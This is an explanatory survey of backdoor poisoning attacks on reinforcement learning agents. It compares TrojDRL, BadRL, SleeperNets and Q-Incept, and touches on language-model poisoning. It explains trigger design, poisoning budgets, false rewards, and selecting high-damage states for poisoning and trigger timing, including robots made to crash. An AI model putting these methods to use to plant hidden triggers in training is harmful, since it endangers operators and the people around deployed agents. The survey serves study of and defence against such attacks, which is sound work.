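# Choosing which states and timesteps to poison in reinforcement learning backdoor attacks

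## What is a backdoor in a reinforcement learning agent, and what does the attacker get to choose?

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error. A program, called the agent, acts in an environment such as a video game or a driving simulator, receives a numerical reward for what happens, and gradually shifts towards behaviour that earns more. In a backdoor attack, the attacker alters a small share of the agent's training experience so that the trained agent behaves normally until a particular pattern appears in its input, and then does something the attacker chose in advance. The lay summary of *Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of a robot that accelerates forward, whatever the consequences, when a certain QR code appears in its camera's view.

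Most of the research takes place in simulation, but Rathbun, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Beware Untrusted Simulators*, trained backdoored agents in a simulator and then ran them on two real robots. One robot normally waited for cross traffic at an intersection, but when the trigger was in view it drove forward and crashed. The other was carrying a ball to a table, and the trigger made it turn sharply and drop the ball.

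An attacker who can alter only a small share of the training has to choose which part to alter. The options are easier to understand once we know what a piece of training experience looks like and how a learning algorithm uses it.

### How an agent learns from recorded steps

At each step of training, the agent observes the state of the environment, and its policy (here a neural network) picks an action. The environment then returns a reward and moves to a new state. An episode is a run of steps from start to finish, such as one game of Breakout. Murphy (2024) explains in *Reinforcement Learning* that researchers often simplify by assuming that the observation reveals the whole state. Backdoor researchers make the same assumption, so by "poisoning a state" they mean changing what the agent sees without changing the environment itself, such as the positions of the ball and paddle in Breakout.

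The agent's goal is a high return, the sum of its rewards over the episode. Later rewards usually count for less. The algorithm multiplies a reward that arrives *k* steps from now by $\gamma^k$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ (gamma) sits a little below 1:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, a point that arrives 100 steps from now is worth about 0.37 of a point today.

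Two functions describe what the agent can expect. The state value $V(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ if the agent simply follows its policy. The action value $Q(s,a)$ is the expected return if it first takes action $a$ and follows its policy after that. The gap between them is the advantage:

$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

A positive advantage means that the action is better than the agent's usual choice in that state. The agent has to estimate the advantage from experience. The simplest estimate adds the reward just received to the discounted value of the next state and subtracts the value of the current one. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) presents this quantity, the temporal-difference error, as a one-step estimate of the advantage. An attacker who adds 1 to the recorded reward also adds 1 to the estimated advantage of the action the agent took.

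Two algorithms recur in the backdoor literature, and they use recorded steps differently. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced the first, proximal policy optimization (PPO). PPO runs the current policy for a fixed number of steps, often in several copies of the environment at once, and estimates an advantage for each step. It then makes several passes over the batch, raising the probability of actions with positive advantage and lowering the probability of the rest. A clipping rule removes the incentive to move an action's probability much more than a set percentage, such as 20%, from its old value. PPO then collects a new batch with the updated policy.

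Deep Q-learning, or DQN, trains a network to estimate $Q$ for the best possible policy, and the agent picks the action with the highest estimate. It stores past steps in a replay buffer and samples from them repeatedly. A corrupted step can therefore influence DQN's training for as long as it stays in the buffer, whereas PPO uses it in one batch and then discards it. Neither algorithm checks whether the recorded steps are genuine, which is enough to make a backdoor possible.

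### The two aims

The attacker wants the trained agent to take the target action when the trigger is present and otherwise to do its job as well as an agent that nobody tampered with. A victim is unlikely to deploy a driving agent, for example, if it drives badly.

Rathbun, Amato and Oprea (2024), in *SleeperNets*, write both aims as formulas. Let $\delta(s)$ be the state $s$ with the trigger added, $a^+$ the target action, $\pi^+$ the backdoored policy and $\pi$ a policy from clean training. The first aim is attack success:

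$$\text{maximise} \quad \mathbb{E}_{s}\left[\pi^+(a^+ \mid \delta(s))\right]$$

This is the probability of the target action in a triggered state, averaged over states. The second aim concerns performance on the ordinary task:

$$\text{minimise} \quad \mathbb{E}_{s}\left[\,\left|V_{\pi^+}(s) - V_{\pi}(s)\right|\,\right]$$

Both values refer to the clean environment, so the expression is the average gap in expected return between the backdoored agent and the clean one. Papers usually report the backdoored agent's return in the clean environment, often as a percentage of an unpoisoned agent's return. Here, stealth means keeping this gap small. That is a narrow use of the word, because an attack can reduce the gap to zero and still leave obvious anomalies in the training data.

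The first formula needs an adjustment for robots, because their actions are continuous quantities, such as motor torques, that will never match a target exactly. Rathbun, Lin and colleagues count a success when every component of the action is within 0.2 of its target value.

A harder problem is that papers average the attack success rate over different states. In *SleeperNets*, Rathbun and colleagues record a clean episode, add the trigger to every observation in it, and compute how likely the target action is. In *BadRL*, Cui, Han and colleagues (2023) count only the states that the attacker chose to trigger at test time, which are states where a wrong action is harmful. An agent that obeys the trigger only in those states would score perfectly on the *BadRL* measure and poorly on the *SleeperNets* one. Success rates from different papers are therefore not always comparable, which matters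 most for attacks that select their states.

*TrojDRL* (Kiourti, Wardega and colleagues) defines the attacker's aims in terms of return. It also requires that an ordinary agent perform about the same with the trigger as without it, a condition that the later formulas omit. Without this condition, the trigger might just be a confusing image that would disrupt any agent, and its effect would not be evidence of a backdoor.

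### One poisoned step

In Breakout, the agent moves a paddle to keep a ball in play, and an attacker might want the paddle to stay still. The attacker first overlays the trigger on the screen image. Kiourti and colleagues used a grey square of 3 by 3 pixels in the top left corner, where nothing relevant to the game happens. The agent picks an action based on the altered image, and the game carries it out. The attacker then replaces the reward with +1 if the paddle stayed still and −1 if it did anything else. The learning algorithm receives the altered image, the action and the false reward as one more step of experience.

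For example, suppose the agent chooses evenly among four actions, the attacker sets the reward to 1 for the target action and −1 for the others, and later rewards do not matter. The triggered state then has a value of ¼ × 1 + ¾ × (−1) = −0.5. The target action has an advantage of 1 − (−0.5) = 1.5 and each of the others has an advantage of −0.5, so the update makes the target action more likely. Once the agent picks it nine times in ten, the state's value has risen to 0.8 and the action's advantage has fallen to 0.2, so the push towards it is weaker.

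The attack needs the −1 penalty as well as the +1 bonus. If the attacker only ever forced the target action and gave a reward of +1 for it, the agent would learn to value the triggered state itself at 1, and the target action would seem no better than average for that state. When Kiourti and colleagues tried the attack on Breakout with the +1 but without the −1, it failed.

*TrojDRL* distinguishes attackers by what they can alter. A weak attacker can change observations and rewards but has to let the agent pick its own action. A strong attacker can also override the action, and alternates between forcing the target action with a reward of +1 and forcing some other action with a reward of −1. In an untargeted variant, the attacker substitutes random actions in triggered states and rewards all of them with +1. The agent learns that any action is rewarded when the trigger is present, so it acts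 almost at random when it sees the trigger.

The calculation above leaves out later rewards, which can outweigh a bonus of 1 in a real task. The *SleeperNets* attack therefore adapts the false reward to the return the agent can expect, while *TrojDRL* uses the same amount everywhere.

### Deciding during the episode or after it

Rathbun, Amato and Oprea also distinguished two kinds of attacker, which differ in when they choose the steps to poison. During the episode, an inner-loop attacker sees the current state, decides immediately whether to add the trigger, watches the agent act and changes the reward. An outer-loop attacker waits until the episode ends, reads the whole record, and edits some of the steps before the learning algorithm uses them. With PPO the edited record goes straight into the next update, and with DQN it goes into the replay buffer.

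An attacker who chooses steps during the episode can judge each one by its state, perhaps using a value estimate prepared beforehand, but cannot know how the episode will turn out. An attacker who chooses after the episode ends can add up the rewards that followed each step and compare all the steps before using any of the poisoning budget.

The edits also differ in their side effects. A trigger shown during play can change what the agent does next, and therefore the rest of the episode. A trigger added afterwards leaves the episode's events unchanged and is paired with an action the agent chose after seeing the clean image, so the target action appears with the trigger only where the agent had already taken that action.

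In the 2024 paper, inner-loop and outer-loop attackers have the same access. They have broken into the machine that runs the training and can see observations, actions, rewards and finished episodes. Two years later, Rathbun and colleagues wrote that outer-loop attacks often require malware that can access the training machine's memory, while someone who only publishes a doctored simulator can mount an inner-loop attack. The later view seems more realistic. A simulator typically receives actions and sends back states, and the victim's own code often computes the rewards, so the simulator's developer may never see a complete record of an episode to edit.

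### Three choices about timing

"When to attack" can refer to three decisions, and papers do not always keep them apart.

The attacker chooses which steps of an episode to poison, and those steps can differ a lot. In Breakout, a selection rule may pick frames in which the ball is about to drop past the paddle or frames in which it is bouncing near the top of the screen.

The attacker also chooses when during training to poison. Early on, the agent acts more or less at random and its value estimates are poor, while near the end its policy has largely settled. The agent can therefore learn different things from the same Breakout frame early and late in training.

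The attacker also chooses when to show the trigger once the agent is in use. By then training has ended, so the attacker can change only what the agent sees, not its rewards or actions. In their tests, Kiourti and colleagues kept the trigger on screen in consecutive frames until the agent lost a life, whereas Cui and colleagues show it only at a few moments when a mistake is especially harmful. The word "sparse" may describe either the poisoning during training or the use of the trigger afterwards, and the two rates can differ widely. In *BadRL*'s Breakout experiment, the attacker poisoned 0.003% of training steps and later showed the trigger in 0.47% of the states the agent met in testing.

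*TrojDRL* represents poisoning during training with a number $P_t$ for each step $t$, equal to 1 if the attacker poisons that step and 0 if not. With $W$ training steps in total, the budget is $B = \sum_t P_t$ and the poisoning rate is $\beta = B/W$. The sequence of $P_t$ values determines where in each episode and how late in training the attacker poisons, and it can be entirely different for two attackers with the same $\beta$.

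### TrojDRL, the starting point

The first version of *TrojDRL* (2019) aimed to show that the backdoors already known from image classifiers extend to agents trained by deep reinforcement learning. The conference paper by Kiourti and colleagues describes the work as the first demonstration on A3C, an algorithm that, like PPO, trains a policy using advantage estimates. The attacker fixed the schedule before training began and poisoned steps at regular intervals throughout training, regardless of what was on the screen. This is uniform poisoning, the baseline for nearly every later method.

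The agents learned five Atari games over 80 million steps each. In targeted attacks, poisoning 20,000 of those steps (0.025%) was enough to make the agents take the target action 99% to 100% of the time when the trigger was present. The paper reports state-of-the-art scores when the trigger was absent. Untargeted attacks needed 80,000 to 320,000 poisoned steps, depending on the game.

Kiourti and colleagues measured the damage by turning on the trigger at a random point in a game and counting how many consecutive states passed before the agent lost a life.

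| Game | Unpoisoned agent | Strong targeted attack | Weak targeted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 822 | 24 | 27 |
| Qbert | 570 | 34 | 35 |
| Seaquest | 274 | 33 | 40 |
| Space Invaders | 221 | 75 | 140 |
| Crazy Climber | 664 | 423 | 483 |

In Breakout, about 20 states pass between hits of the ball, so a backdoored agent typically lost the ball at the first or second opportunity. The weak attacker did nearly as well as the strong one in most games, so control over the agent's actions is not essential. The results in the last two rows are less clear. In Crazy Climber, the spread between trials was as large as the averages. Survival time is also the wrong measure for that game, because the triggered agents gained no points before failing, while the unpoisoned agent gained 13,870. The triggered agents apparently stopped climbing but didn't fall any sooner.

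Kiourti and colleagues' experiments on timing are brief but influenced much of the later work. In Breakout, their attack failed when all 20,000 poisoned steps came at the start, middle, or end of training, but worked when the same number was spread evenly. Increasing the number to a million, 1.25% of all steps, did not help, because the agent then failed to learn the game. These results show that the schedule can decide whether an attack works when the number of poisoned steps is fixed, but they are learning curves from a single game, which is too little to establish a general rule about timing.

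Later tests suggest that the method works better on Atari games than on simulated robots. Rathbun, Lin and colleagues ran it against PPO agents on four Atari games, at a poisoning rate of 0.3%, and got success rates between 88.2% and 98.6%. They then adapted it to simulated robots with continuous actions and raised the rate to 1%. Success fell to 65.5% on a reaching task, 25.6% on a hopping robot and 20.3% on a running one, and the running robot's clean return dropped to about a third of normal. A better adaptation may exist, since they made this one for comparison with their own attack. Still, twelve times the original poisoning rate of 0.025% gave a weaker result on Atari, and forty times gave poor results on the robots, so it is hard to assume that the original rate would be enough for other tasks and algorithms.

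Kiourti and colleagues saw the fixed schedule as a first step. They planned attacks that would time the poisoning based on the state of the learning agent, and warned that evaluating the agent during training could add significant computation.

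## Why can so few poisoned steps plant a reliable backdoor?

In *TrojDRL*, the attacker alters 0.025% of training steps, or one in 4,000. The other 3,999 reward the agent for doing its job well, but they mostly don't cancel the effect of the altered step, because they concern different states.

### Clean training rarely contradicts the planted rule

Suppose that staying still in some Breakout frame really earns 0, and the attacker writes in a reward of 1. Without a trigger, the false rewards mix with honest ones for the same frame. If a share $\beta$ of them are false, the average reward for staying still is

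$$(1-\beta)\times 0+\beta\times 1=\beta$$

Without a trigger, poisoning 0.025% of steps would shift the average reward for staying still by only 0.00025, too little to change what the agent does. With a trigger, the false rewards appear only in frames with the grey square, where no unaltered rewards dilute them. The average reward for staying still in those frames is therefore 1, however small the poisoning rate $\beta$ is.

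A few poisoned steps can plant a reliable backdoor only if the trigger rarely appears in ordinary training. Rathbun and colleagues assume in their proofs that it never does, but note that rarity is enough in practice. They designed their triggers to meet this condition. In Safety Car, a simulated robot car has to reach a goal in an environment with one vase. The trigger makes the car's sensors report four vases, one on each side. In a bitcoin-trading task, the trigger is an extra yes-or-no input that is switched on only in poisoned steps.

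A neural network uses the same weights for all frames, so what it learns from a few thousand triggered frames can carry over to frames it has never seen with the trigger. A learner that stored a separate value for every frame would have to see the trigger on each one. The trigger is easy to learn because it is the same patch in the same place every time, while Breakout's ball, paddle and bricks keep changing. The rule "stay still when the patch is there" is also much simpler than a policy for playing the game. In *TrojDRL*, smaller patches needed more poisoning, which makes sense if fainter cues are harder for the network to detect.

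*Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies* (2025) shows that a visual cue can be enough to plant a backdoor, even without false rewards. Behavioural cloning trains a policy to copy recorded demonstrations, without using rewards. The researchers put a small red patch on some of the frames in which the demonstrator pressed the gas, and left the recorded actions unchanged. Every example was still correct, but the patch appeared only on frames where the action was "gas". With the patch on 5% of the gas frames, or 2.31% of the whole dataset, the attacker's control over the trained policy rose from chance level to about 100%.

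### Clean updates can erase the backdoor

Shared weights also make a backdoor fragile. A triggered Breakout frame is nearly identical to the clean one, so an ordinary update that makes "move right" more likely in the clean frame tends to do the same in the triggered frame, unless the network already responds strongly to the trigger patch. Clean steps never show the trigger, but they keep changing the weights the backdoor depends on, so the network can lose the backdoor between poisoned steps. This is called catastrophic forgetting. About 4,000 steps pass between poisoned steps at a poisoning rate of 0.025%, and about 33,000 at 0.003%.

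Cui and colleagues thought earlier attacks needed so much poisoning because of forgetting. They optimised the trigger, rather than designing it by hand, so that triggered frames would change the weights in much the same way as clean frames. The idea was that ordinary training would then strengthen the backdoor as well.

BadRL compared a hand-made trigger with an optimised one in Breakout, placing both in states where a wrong action is harmful. With the hand-made trigger, the attack success rate was 100% when 0.3% of steps were poisoned, 93% at 0.03% and only 4% at 0.003%. With the optimised trigger, it was 100% at all three rates. Choosing harmful states was therefore not enough to make the attack reliable at the lowest rate, which also required the optimised trigger.

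That comparison doesn't prove that forgetting was the problem, because at 0.003% the agent may never have learned the hand-made trigger. A direct test would be to plant a working backdoor, stop poisoning and continue training.

Souly, Rando and colleagues ran this test on a language model in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). They trained the model to switch from English to German after a trigger phrase. Once the backdoor worked almost every time, they trained the model on clean text for at least 1,700 more steps. The success rate slowly fell, so forgetting does occur in at least one kind of network. The speed of the decline depended on how they had mixed the poisoned text into the earlier training, but they compared only three mixtures and drew no conclusion about which one makes a backdoor last longest.

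### What BadRL's theorem proves

Cui and colleagues also prove that a policy satisfying both of the attacker's aims exists. Their attacker has a set of targeted states, such as the Breakout frames in which the best move is to the right. Let $\pi^*$ be the best policy in the clean environment and $s_0$ the starting state. The theorem states that there is a policy $\pi^+$ with

$$\pi^+(\delta(s)) = a^+ \ \text{ for every targeted state } s, \qquad \mathbb{E}\left[V_{\pi^+}(s_0)\right] = \mathbb{E}\left[V_{\pi^*}(s_0)\right]$$

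where both values refer to the clean environment. In words, the policy always takes the target action in a triggered targeted state, and loses nothing when the trigger is absent.

The theorem has two assumptions:

- A targeted state with the trigger added is never a state of the clean environment.
- Each targeted state has only one best action.

The proof constructs an altered environment that replaces each targeted state with its triggered version and swaps the effects of the best action and the target action there. In a triggered Breakout frame, staying still has the effect that moving right used to have, and vice versa. This is the original game with some labels exchanged, so its best policy is the original best policy with the same labels exchanged. That policy stays still in triggered frames and plays normally elsewhere. Without the second assumption, the target action would still be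 among the best actions in a triggered state, but might not be the only one.

The existence of a suitable policy is a weak guarantee, because the first assumption already lets us write down one that follows $\pi^*$ in every normal state and takes the target action in every triggered one. The construction also shows that a perfect learner would find such a policy in a suitably altered environment. However, every targeted state in that environment has the trigger, and the theorem does not include the poisoning budget. It therefore does not establish how many poisoned steps are enough, whether a network trained on limited data will find the policy, or whether the policy will survive clean updates. The actual attack also uses false rewards instead of swapped consequences.

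Rathbun and colleagues analyze a setting closer to real training, in which the agent meets triggered states with probability $\beta$ and clean states otherwise, and the attacker adapts the false rewards to the agent's expected return. They prove that the best policy in this mixture takes the target action in every triggered state and is also the best policy for the clean task. This holds for any $\beta$ above zero, so in theory training should reach the same result whether the attacker poisons 0.1% of steps or 5%. In practice, training stops well short of the best policy, and the poisoning rate then makes a large difference.

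### How success changes with the poisoning budget

Rathbun and colleagues measured the difference in Highway Merge, a driving simulation in which the agent should move left to make room for a car joining the road. The target action was to merge right. They compared SleeperNets with versions of TrojDRL and BadRL that could not override the agent's actions. BadRL used a hand-made trigger. All three attacks used a reward bonus or penalty of 40, because the researchers had switched off SleeperNets' adjustment of this amount to the expected return. The table gives attack success rates, averaged over three training runs.

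| Poisoning budget | SleeperNets | TrojDRL | BadRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.1% | 4.7% | 0.2% |
| 0.25% | 95.1% | 5.0% | 0.3% |
| 0.5% | 100% | 57.2% | 0.2% |
| 1% | 100% | 73.0% | 0.2% |
| 2.5% | 100% | 92.1% | 10.9% |
| 5% | 99.9% | 83.9% | 37.4% |

(The paper's appendix appears to swap the labels of TrojDRL and BadRL for this experiment; its main text gives them in the order above.)

SleeperNets passed 95% success at a budget of 0.25%, with a clean return about 1% below normal. TrojDRL needed a budget of 2.5%, ten times as large, to pass 90%, and its clean return was 11% below normal. Doubling that budget lowered both TrojDRL's success rate and its clean return. SleeperNets chooses its steps at random, so its advantage did not come from picking better ones. Rathbun and colleagues attribute it to the outer-loop attacker's view of the whole episode. SleeperNets also corrects the reward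 of the step before each poisoned one, which may have contributed.

When the share of poisoned steps rose from 0.1% to 0.25%, SleeperNets went from almost no effect to almost complete control. Forgetting could produce a threshold like this if, at low rates, the effect of one poisoned step fades before the next one arrives. Or 0.1% may simply have given the agent too few examples to learn from.

The budget also doesn't measure how strongly each poisoned step influences the agent. When Rathbun and colleagues kept the budget at 0.5% and raised the reward bonus from 10 to 40 on Highway Merge, TrojDRL's success rate rose from 4% to 57% and SleeperNets' rose from 84% to 100%. An attacker can thus partly make up for poisoning few steps by using large false rewards. *Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* reports that agents earned only about 15 in a whole episode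 of this task. When that later paper limited false rewards to the range the task normally produces, SleeperNets succeeded only 1.5% of the time, even with 10% of steps poisoned.

### Does the count matter, or the rate?

A very small percentage of a training run can still be a lot of steps. In a run of 10 million steps, 0.025% is 2,500 steps and 0.003% is 300. The runs in *TrojDRL* were much longer, so 0.025% was 20,000 steps. If success depends on the percentage of steps poisoned, 2,500 should be enough for the 10-million-step run, but if it depends on the number, the attacker still needs 20,000, which is 0.2% of that run.

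The experiments above cannot separate the effect of the number of poisoned steps from the effect of the poisoning rate. Cui and colleagues kept the length of training the same at all three rates in Breakout, so the number changed with the rate. The Highway Merge experiment has the same limitation because it varied only the budget. To separate the effects, researchers would have to put the same number of poisoned steps into runs of different lengths.

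Souly and colleagues did the equivalent for language models, and found that the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share of the training data. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The same 250 poisoned documents worked at every size, although the largest models saw over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The attack failed with 100 documents. The number also mattered more than the share when they fine-tuned existing models on smaller datasets.

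It is unclear how far this carries over to reinforcement learning. A language model trains on a fixed body of text, whereas an agent's behaviour determines what data it sees next. The same number of poisoned steps can also be used in very different numbers of updates under PPO and DQN. This could matter because Souly and colleagues needed more poisoned examples when they packed them densely into each batch. They suggest that a model needs a certain number of successive updates on poisoned data to learn the backdoor, which would make the number of updates more important than the number of examples. In reinforcement learning, the number and rate of poisoned steps both seem likely to matter, because the agent needs enough of them to learn the rule and has to meet them often enough to keep it.

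Cui and colleagues report in BadRL that their attack on Breakout reached 100% success after 30,000 training steps. At a poisoning rate of 0.003%, that is about one poisoned step, and a single example seems unlikely to have taught the agent the rule. They may be counting network updates that each cover many steps of the game. Or the optimised trigger may push even a clean agent towards the target action, which none of the paper's four measures of success would reveal.

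### Published rates

The table below lists rates, from lowest to highest, for attacks on agents that gather their own experience. Q-Incept is the attack from *Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*, which keeps its false rewards within the task's normal range. The row on simulated robots is for the version of TrojDRL that Rathbun, Lin and colleagues adapted to continuous actions.

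| Attack | Environment | Poisoning rate | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadRL, optimised trigger | Qbert, Space Invaders | 0.002% | 100% |
| BadRL, optimised trigger | Pong, Breakout | 0.003% | 100% |
| SleeperNets | Bitcoin trading | 0.005% | 100% |
| TrojDRL | Atari games | 0.025% | 99–100% |
| SleeperNets | Breakout, Qbert | 0.03% | 100% |
| Q-Incept | Breakout, Safety Car | 0.05% | 100% |
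| Q-Incept | Qbert | 0.1% | 100% |
| Q-Incept | Frogger, Pacman | 0.3% | 100% |
| SleeperNets | Car Racing, Safety Car, Highway Merge | 0.5% | 100% |
| Q-Incept | CAGE-2 (defending a computer network) | 1% | 93% |
| TrojDRL, adapted | Simulated robots | 1% | 20–66% |
| Q-Incept | Highway Merge | 10% | 62% |

The attacks can't be ranked from these results, because the success rates of BadRL and SleeperNets are averages over different sets of states and the attackers have different powers. The table shows BadRL in its strongest form, which overrides the agent's actions during training and, according to Rathbun and colleagues, needs access to the agent's network to optimise the trigger. SleeperNets changes only observations and rewards, but its rewards can be far larger than any the task produces. These differences largely explain how Highway Merge can appear both at 0.5% with complete success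 and at 10% with partial success.

Researchers chose to test these rates for various reasons, and lower rates would also work. Rathbun and colleagues set a budget for each environment near the point below which all three of their attacks became much less effective. These budgets are upper limits, because the researchers stopped poisoning whenever the current success rate reached 100%. On Breakout, the actual poisoning rate of SleeperNets fell to 0.001%.

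Even so, some tasks are clearly harder to poison than others when the method is the same. Q-Incept reached 100% success on Breakout at a poisoning rate of 0.05%, but only 62% on Highway Merge at a rate of 10%, with the same success measure and reward limits.

Poisoning rates are often higher when the agent learns from a fixed dataset instead of by acting in the environment. The cloning experiment needed 2.31% for its near-perfect control, about 90 times the rate in *TrojDRL*. *BAFFLE* (2022), which attacks offline reinforcement learning, tested rates of 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%. It found that normal performance dropped as the rate rose, and recommended 10%. That was the lowest rate tested, so offline agents may be vulnerable to much lower rates.

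## How do attackers find the states where a wrong action costs most?

BadRL has the lowest poisoning rates of any attack covered so far, at 0.002% to 0.003% of training steps. Cui and colleagues designed it because they thought much of the effort in earlier attacks went to moments that hardly matter. In Breakout, for example, the paddle can safely stand still for a while after the ball bounces up towards the bricks, but the agent loses a life if the paddle stands still while the ball is coming down on the other side of the screen. BadRL scores each state by how much reward the agent would lose by taking a wrong action there, and the attacker poisons only high-scoring states. After training, the attacker uses the same score to decide when to show the trigger.

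### Attack value

The score compares two actions in the same state. Let $Q^*(s,a)$ be the expected return if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and plays as well as possible from then on. The attack value is

$$V_A(s) = Q^*(s, \pi^*(s)) - Q^*(s, a^+)$$

where $\pi^*(s)$ is the best action and $a^+$ is the target action. This is the return the agent loses by taking the target action once and then playing perfectly. It is zero if the target action happens to be the best one, and otherwise positive.

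Because $Q^*$ covers the rest of the game, the score includes delayed consequences. Standing still in Breakout does not change that frame's reward, but it may make the player miss the ball a second later. Cui and colleagues also leave out the discount factor, so a point lost late in the game counts as much as one lost immediately.

In the Breakout example, the attacker wants the paddle to stay still when it should move right. The attack value is small while the ball is still high up, because the agent can make up for one missed move by moving right in the next few frames. It is large once the ball has almost reached the paddle's level and the agent has no time to recover.

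### The selection rule

Before the attack, the attacker uses a simulator of the clean task to estimate $Q^*$. During the victim's training, the attacker then does the following at each step:

1. Check the budget, and leave the step alone if the share of steps poisoned so far has reached the limit.
2. Work out the best action in the current state, and continue only if it is a particular action chosen in advance, such as "move right" in the Breakout example.
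3. Compute the attack value and add it to a running list of the values of all such states met so far.
4. Poison the step if its value is in the top *k* percent of the list.

To poison a step, the attacker adds the trigger and forces an action, alternating between target and non-target actions as the strong attacker in *TrojDRL* does. The attacker sets the bonus to the smallest positive reward in the game so that the false rewards look like ordinary ones.

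With the running list, the attacker doesn't need to set a cutoff in points, which would mean different things in games with different scoring. An inner-loop attacker can also use the list to judge a state before seeing the rest of the episode.

### A five-step example

Suppose an attacker can poison two of the following five steps. In all five, the best action is the one the attacker wants to replace.

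| Step | Return after the best action | Return after the target action | Attack value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 9.8 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 9.0 | 8.9 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 8.0 | 2.0 | 6.0 |
| 4 | 7.0 | 6.5 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 6.0 | 1.0 | 5.0 |

The budget should go to steps 3 and 5, which have an average attack value of 5.5, compared with about 2.4 for two steps chosen at random. Step 1 has the highest expected return, but a wrong action there barely reduces that return, so an attacker who looked for states with high expected return would choose badly.

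The total damage from attacking several steps is not the sum of their attack values. The attack values of steps 3 and 5 sum to 11.0, but the agent's expected return from step 3 onward is only 8.0. If the agent takes the wrong action at step 3, it may never reach the state in step 5.

An attacker who sees the steps one at a time also needs earlier values to compare them with. Suppose *k* is 40 and the list starts out empty. Step 1 has the highest value so far because it is the only one, so the attacker poisons it. Step 2 ranks last and step 3 ranks first, so the attacker poisons step 3 and reaches the poisoning limit before step 5. With a list of several thousand earlier values, most of them small, steps 3 and 5 would qualify and step 1 would not. The problem therefore affects only the beginning of training.

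The budget check has a larger effect on the schedule. In the published pseudocode, the attacker compares the number of poisoned steps with the number of training steps so far. At a limit of 0.003%, the attacker must wait until about step 33,000 to poison a second step and about step 67,000 to poison a third. Each time the budget allows another step, the attacker takes the first state in the top *k* percent, which may not be the best of the next 33,000. In Breakout the ball comes down to the paddle about every 20 states, so a suitable state should soon appear. The poisoned steps would then fall at almost regular intervals, as in *TrojDRL*, except that the attacker delays each one until the next state where a mistake would do a lot of harm.

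The text of the paper instead describes the limit as a hard stop once the total budget for the run is used up. With that limit alone, the attacker could use all the poisoned steps early in training. This could matter because the attack in *TrojDRL* failed on Breakout when all the poisoning came in one part of training.

### Earlier work on timing attacks

The idea of attacking only when a wrong action does the most harm came from research on unpoisoned agents. In *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017) made tiny changes to the images that normally trained agents saw, computing each change to switch the agent from its most preferred action to its least preferred one. Earlier researchers had altered every frame, which makes an attack easier to notice, so Lin and colleagues looked for a small set of frames they could alter to do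 as much harm.

Finding the best set is difficult. An episode of *L* steps has $2^L$ possible schedules, which is already more than a million for 20 steps, and every attack changes what the agent sees next. Lin and colleagues used a shortcut based on how strongly the agent prefers one action to another:

$$c(s) = \max_a \pi(a \mid s) - \min_a \pi(a \mid s)$$

The attacker acts whenever $c(s)$, which measures how strongly the agent prefers some actions over others, reaches a threshold. For DQN agents, the attacker first converts the estimated action values into probabilities. In Pong, a trained agent has little preference while the ball is far from its paddle, but strongly prefers one direction when the ball is about to get past.

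The method was tested on five Atari games, with agents trained by DQN and by A3C. On average, attacking about 25% of the steps reduced the agent's score as much as attacking every step.

The strength of an agent's preference for an action is only a rough guide to the loss from a wrong one. An agent trained with A3C or PPO can become almost certain about an action that is only slightly better than the others, because training keeps making that action more likely. Attack value directly measures the loss from the particular action the attacker has planted, but it is harder to obtain. Lin and colleagues could read preferences from the victim's own network, whereas BadRL requires an estimate of the best possible play.

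### Timing the trigger after training

Once the agent is in use, the BadRL attacker observes each state the agent meets, computes its attack value and shows the trigger only if the state ranks high enough. If the backdoor works, the agent takes the target action in that state and then returns to playing normally.

Attack value works well for finding these states because it is the expected loss from one wrong action by an agent that otherwise plays perfectly. The case for using it during training is less direct, since a damaging mistake isn't necessarily easy to teach. The main reason to train on these states is that the attacker plans to show the trigger in similar ones later, so the agent doesn't have to learn to obey it everywhere.

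Cui and colleagues tested BadRL on four Atari games, poisoning 0.003% of training steps in Pong and Breakout and 0.002% in Qbert and Space Invaders. They used the same rates for TrojDRL. Each result covers 150 test episodes, 30 for each of five random training seeds.

In the table below, clean return is a percentage of a normally trained agent's return. The loss of return is how far the agent's return falls below a normally trained agent's when the attacker uses the trigger. The last column is the share of states in which the attacker showed the trigger.

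| Game | Attack | Clean return | Attack success rate | Loss of return | States with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | BadRL | 100% | 100% | 100% | 4.69% |
| Pong | TrojDRL | 98.7% | 99.4% | 87.8% | 12.47% |
| Breakout | BadRL | 100% | 100% | 84.9% | 0.47% |
| Breakout | TrojDRL | 94.9% | 26.8% | 3.1% | 1.04% |
| Qbert | BadRL | 93.9% | 100% | 75.9% | 0.99% |
| Qbert | TrojDRL | 78.0% | 35.3% | 5.4% | 2.02% |
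| Space Invaders | BadRL | 99.2% | 100% | 76.1% | 4.90% |
| Space Invaders | TrojDRL | 95.5% | 15.9% | 32.6% | 8.62% |

In Breakout, the attacker cut the agent's return by 85% by showing the trigger in about one state in 210. The share of states needed varied more in Space Invaders, where the standard deviation (7.1 percentage points) was larger than the average.

The comparison with TrojDRL is harder to interpret, because the two attacks used the trigger differently in testing. Cui and colleagues showed TrojDRL's trigger in consecutive states until it had appeared in twice as many states as BadRL's or the game ended. In *TrojDRL*'s own tests, the trigger stayed on until the agent lost a life, which took 24 states on average in Breakout. A shorter run of triggers could begin and end while the ball was far from the paddle, and would then do no harm even if the agent always responded to the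 trigger.

TrojDRL also poisoned at a far lower rate here than in its original experiments. Its usual rate of 0.025% is about eight times the rate used here in Pong and Breakout, and over twelve times the rate in the other two games. The low success rates in the table show that TrojDRL needs more poisoned steps than BadRL, but not that the choice of steps is the reason.

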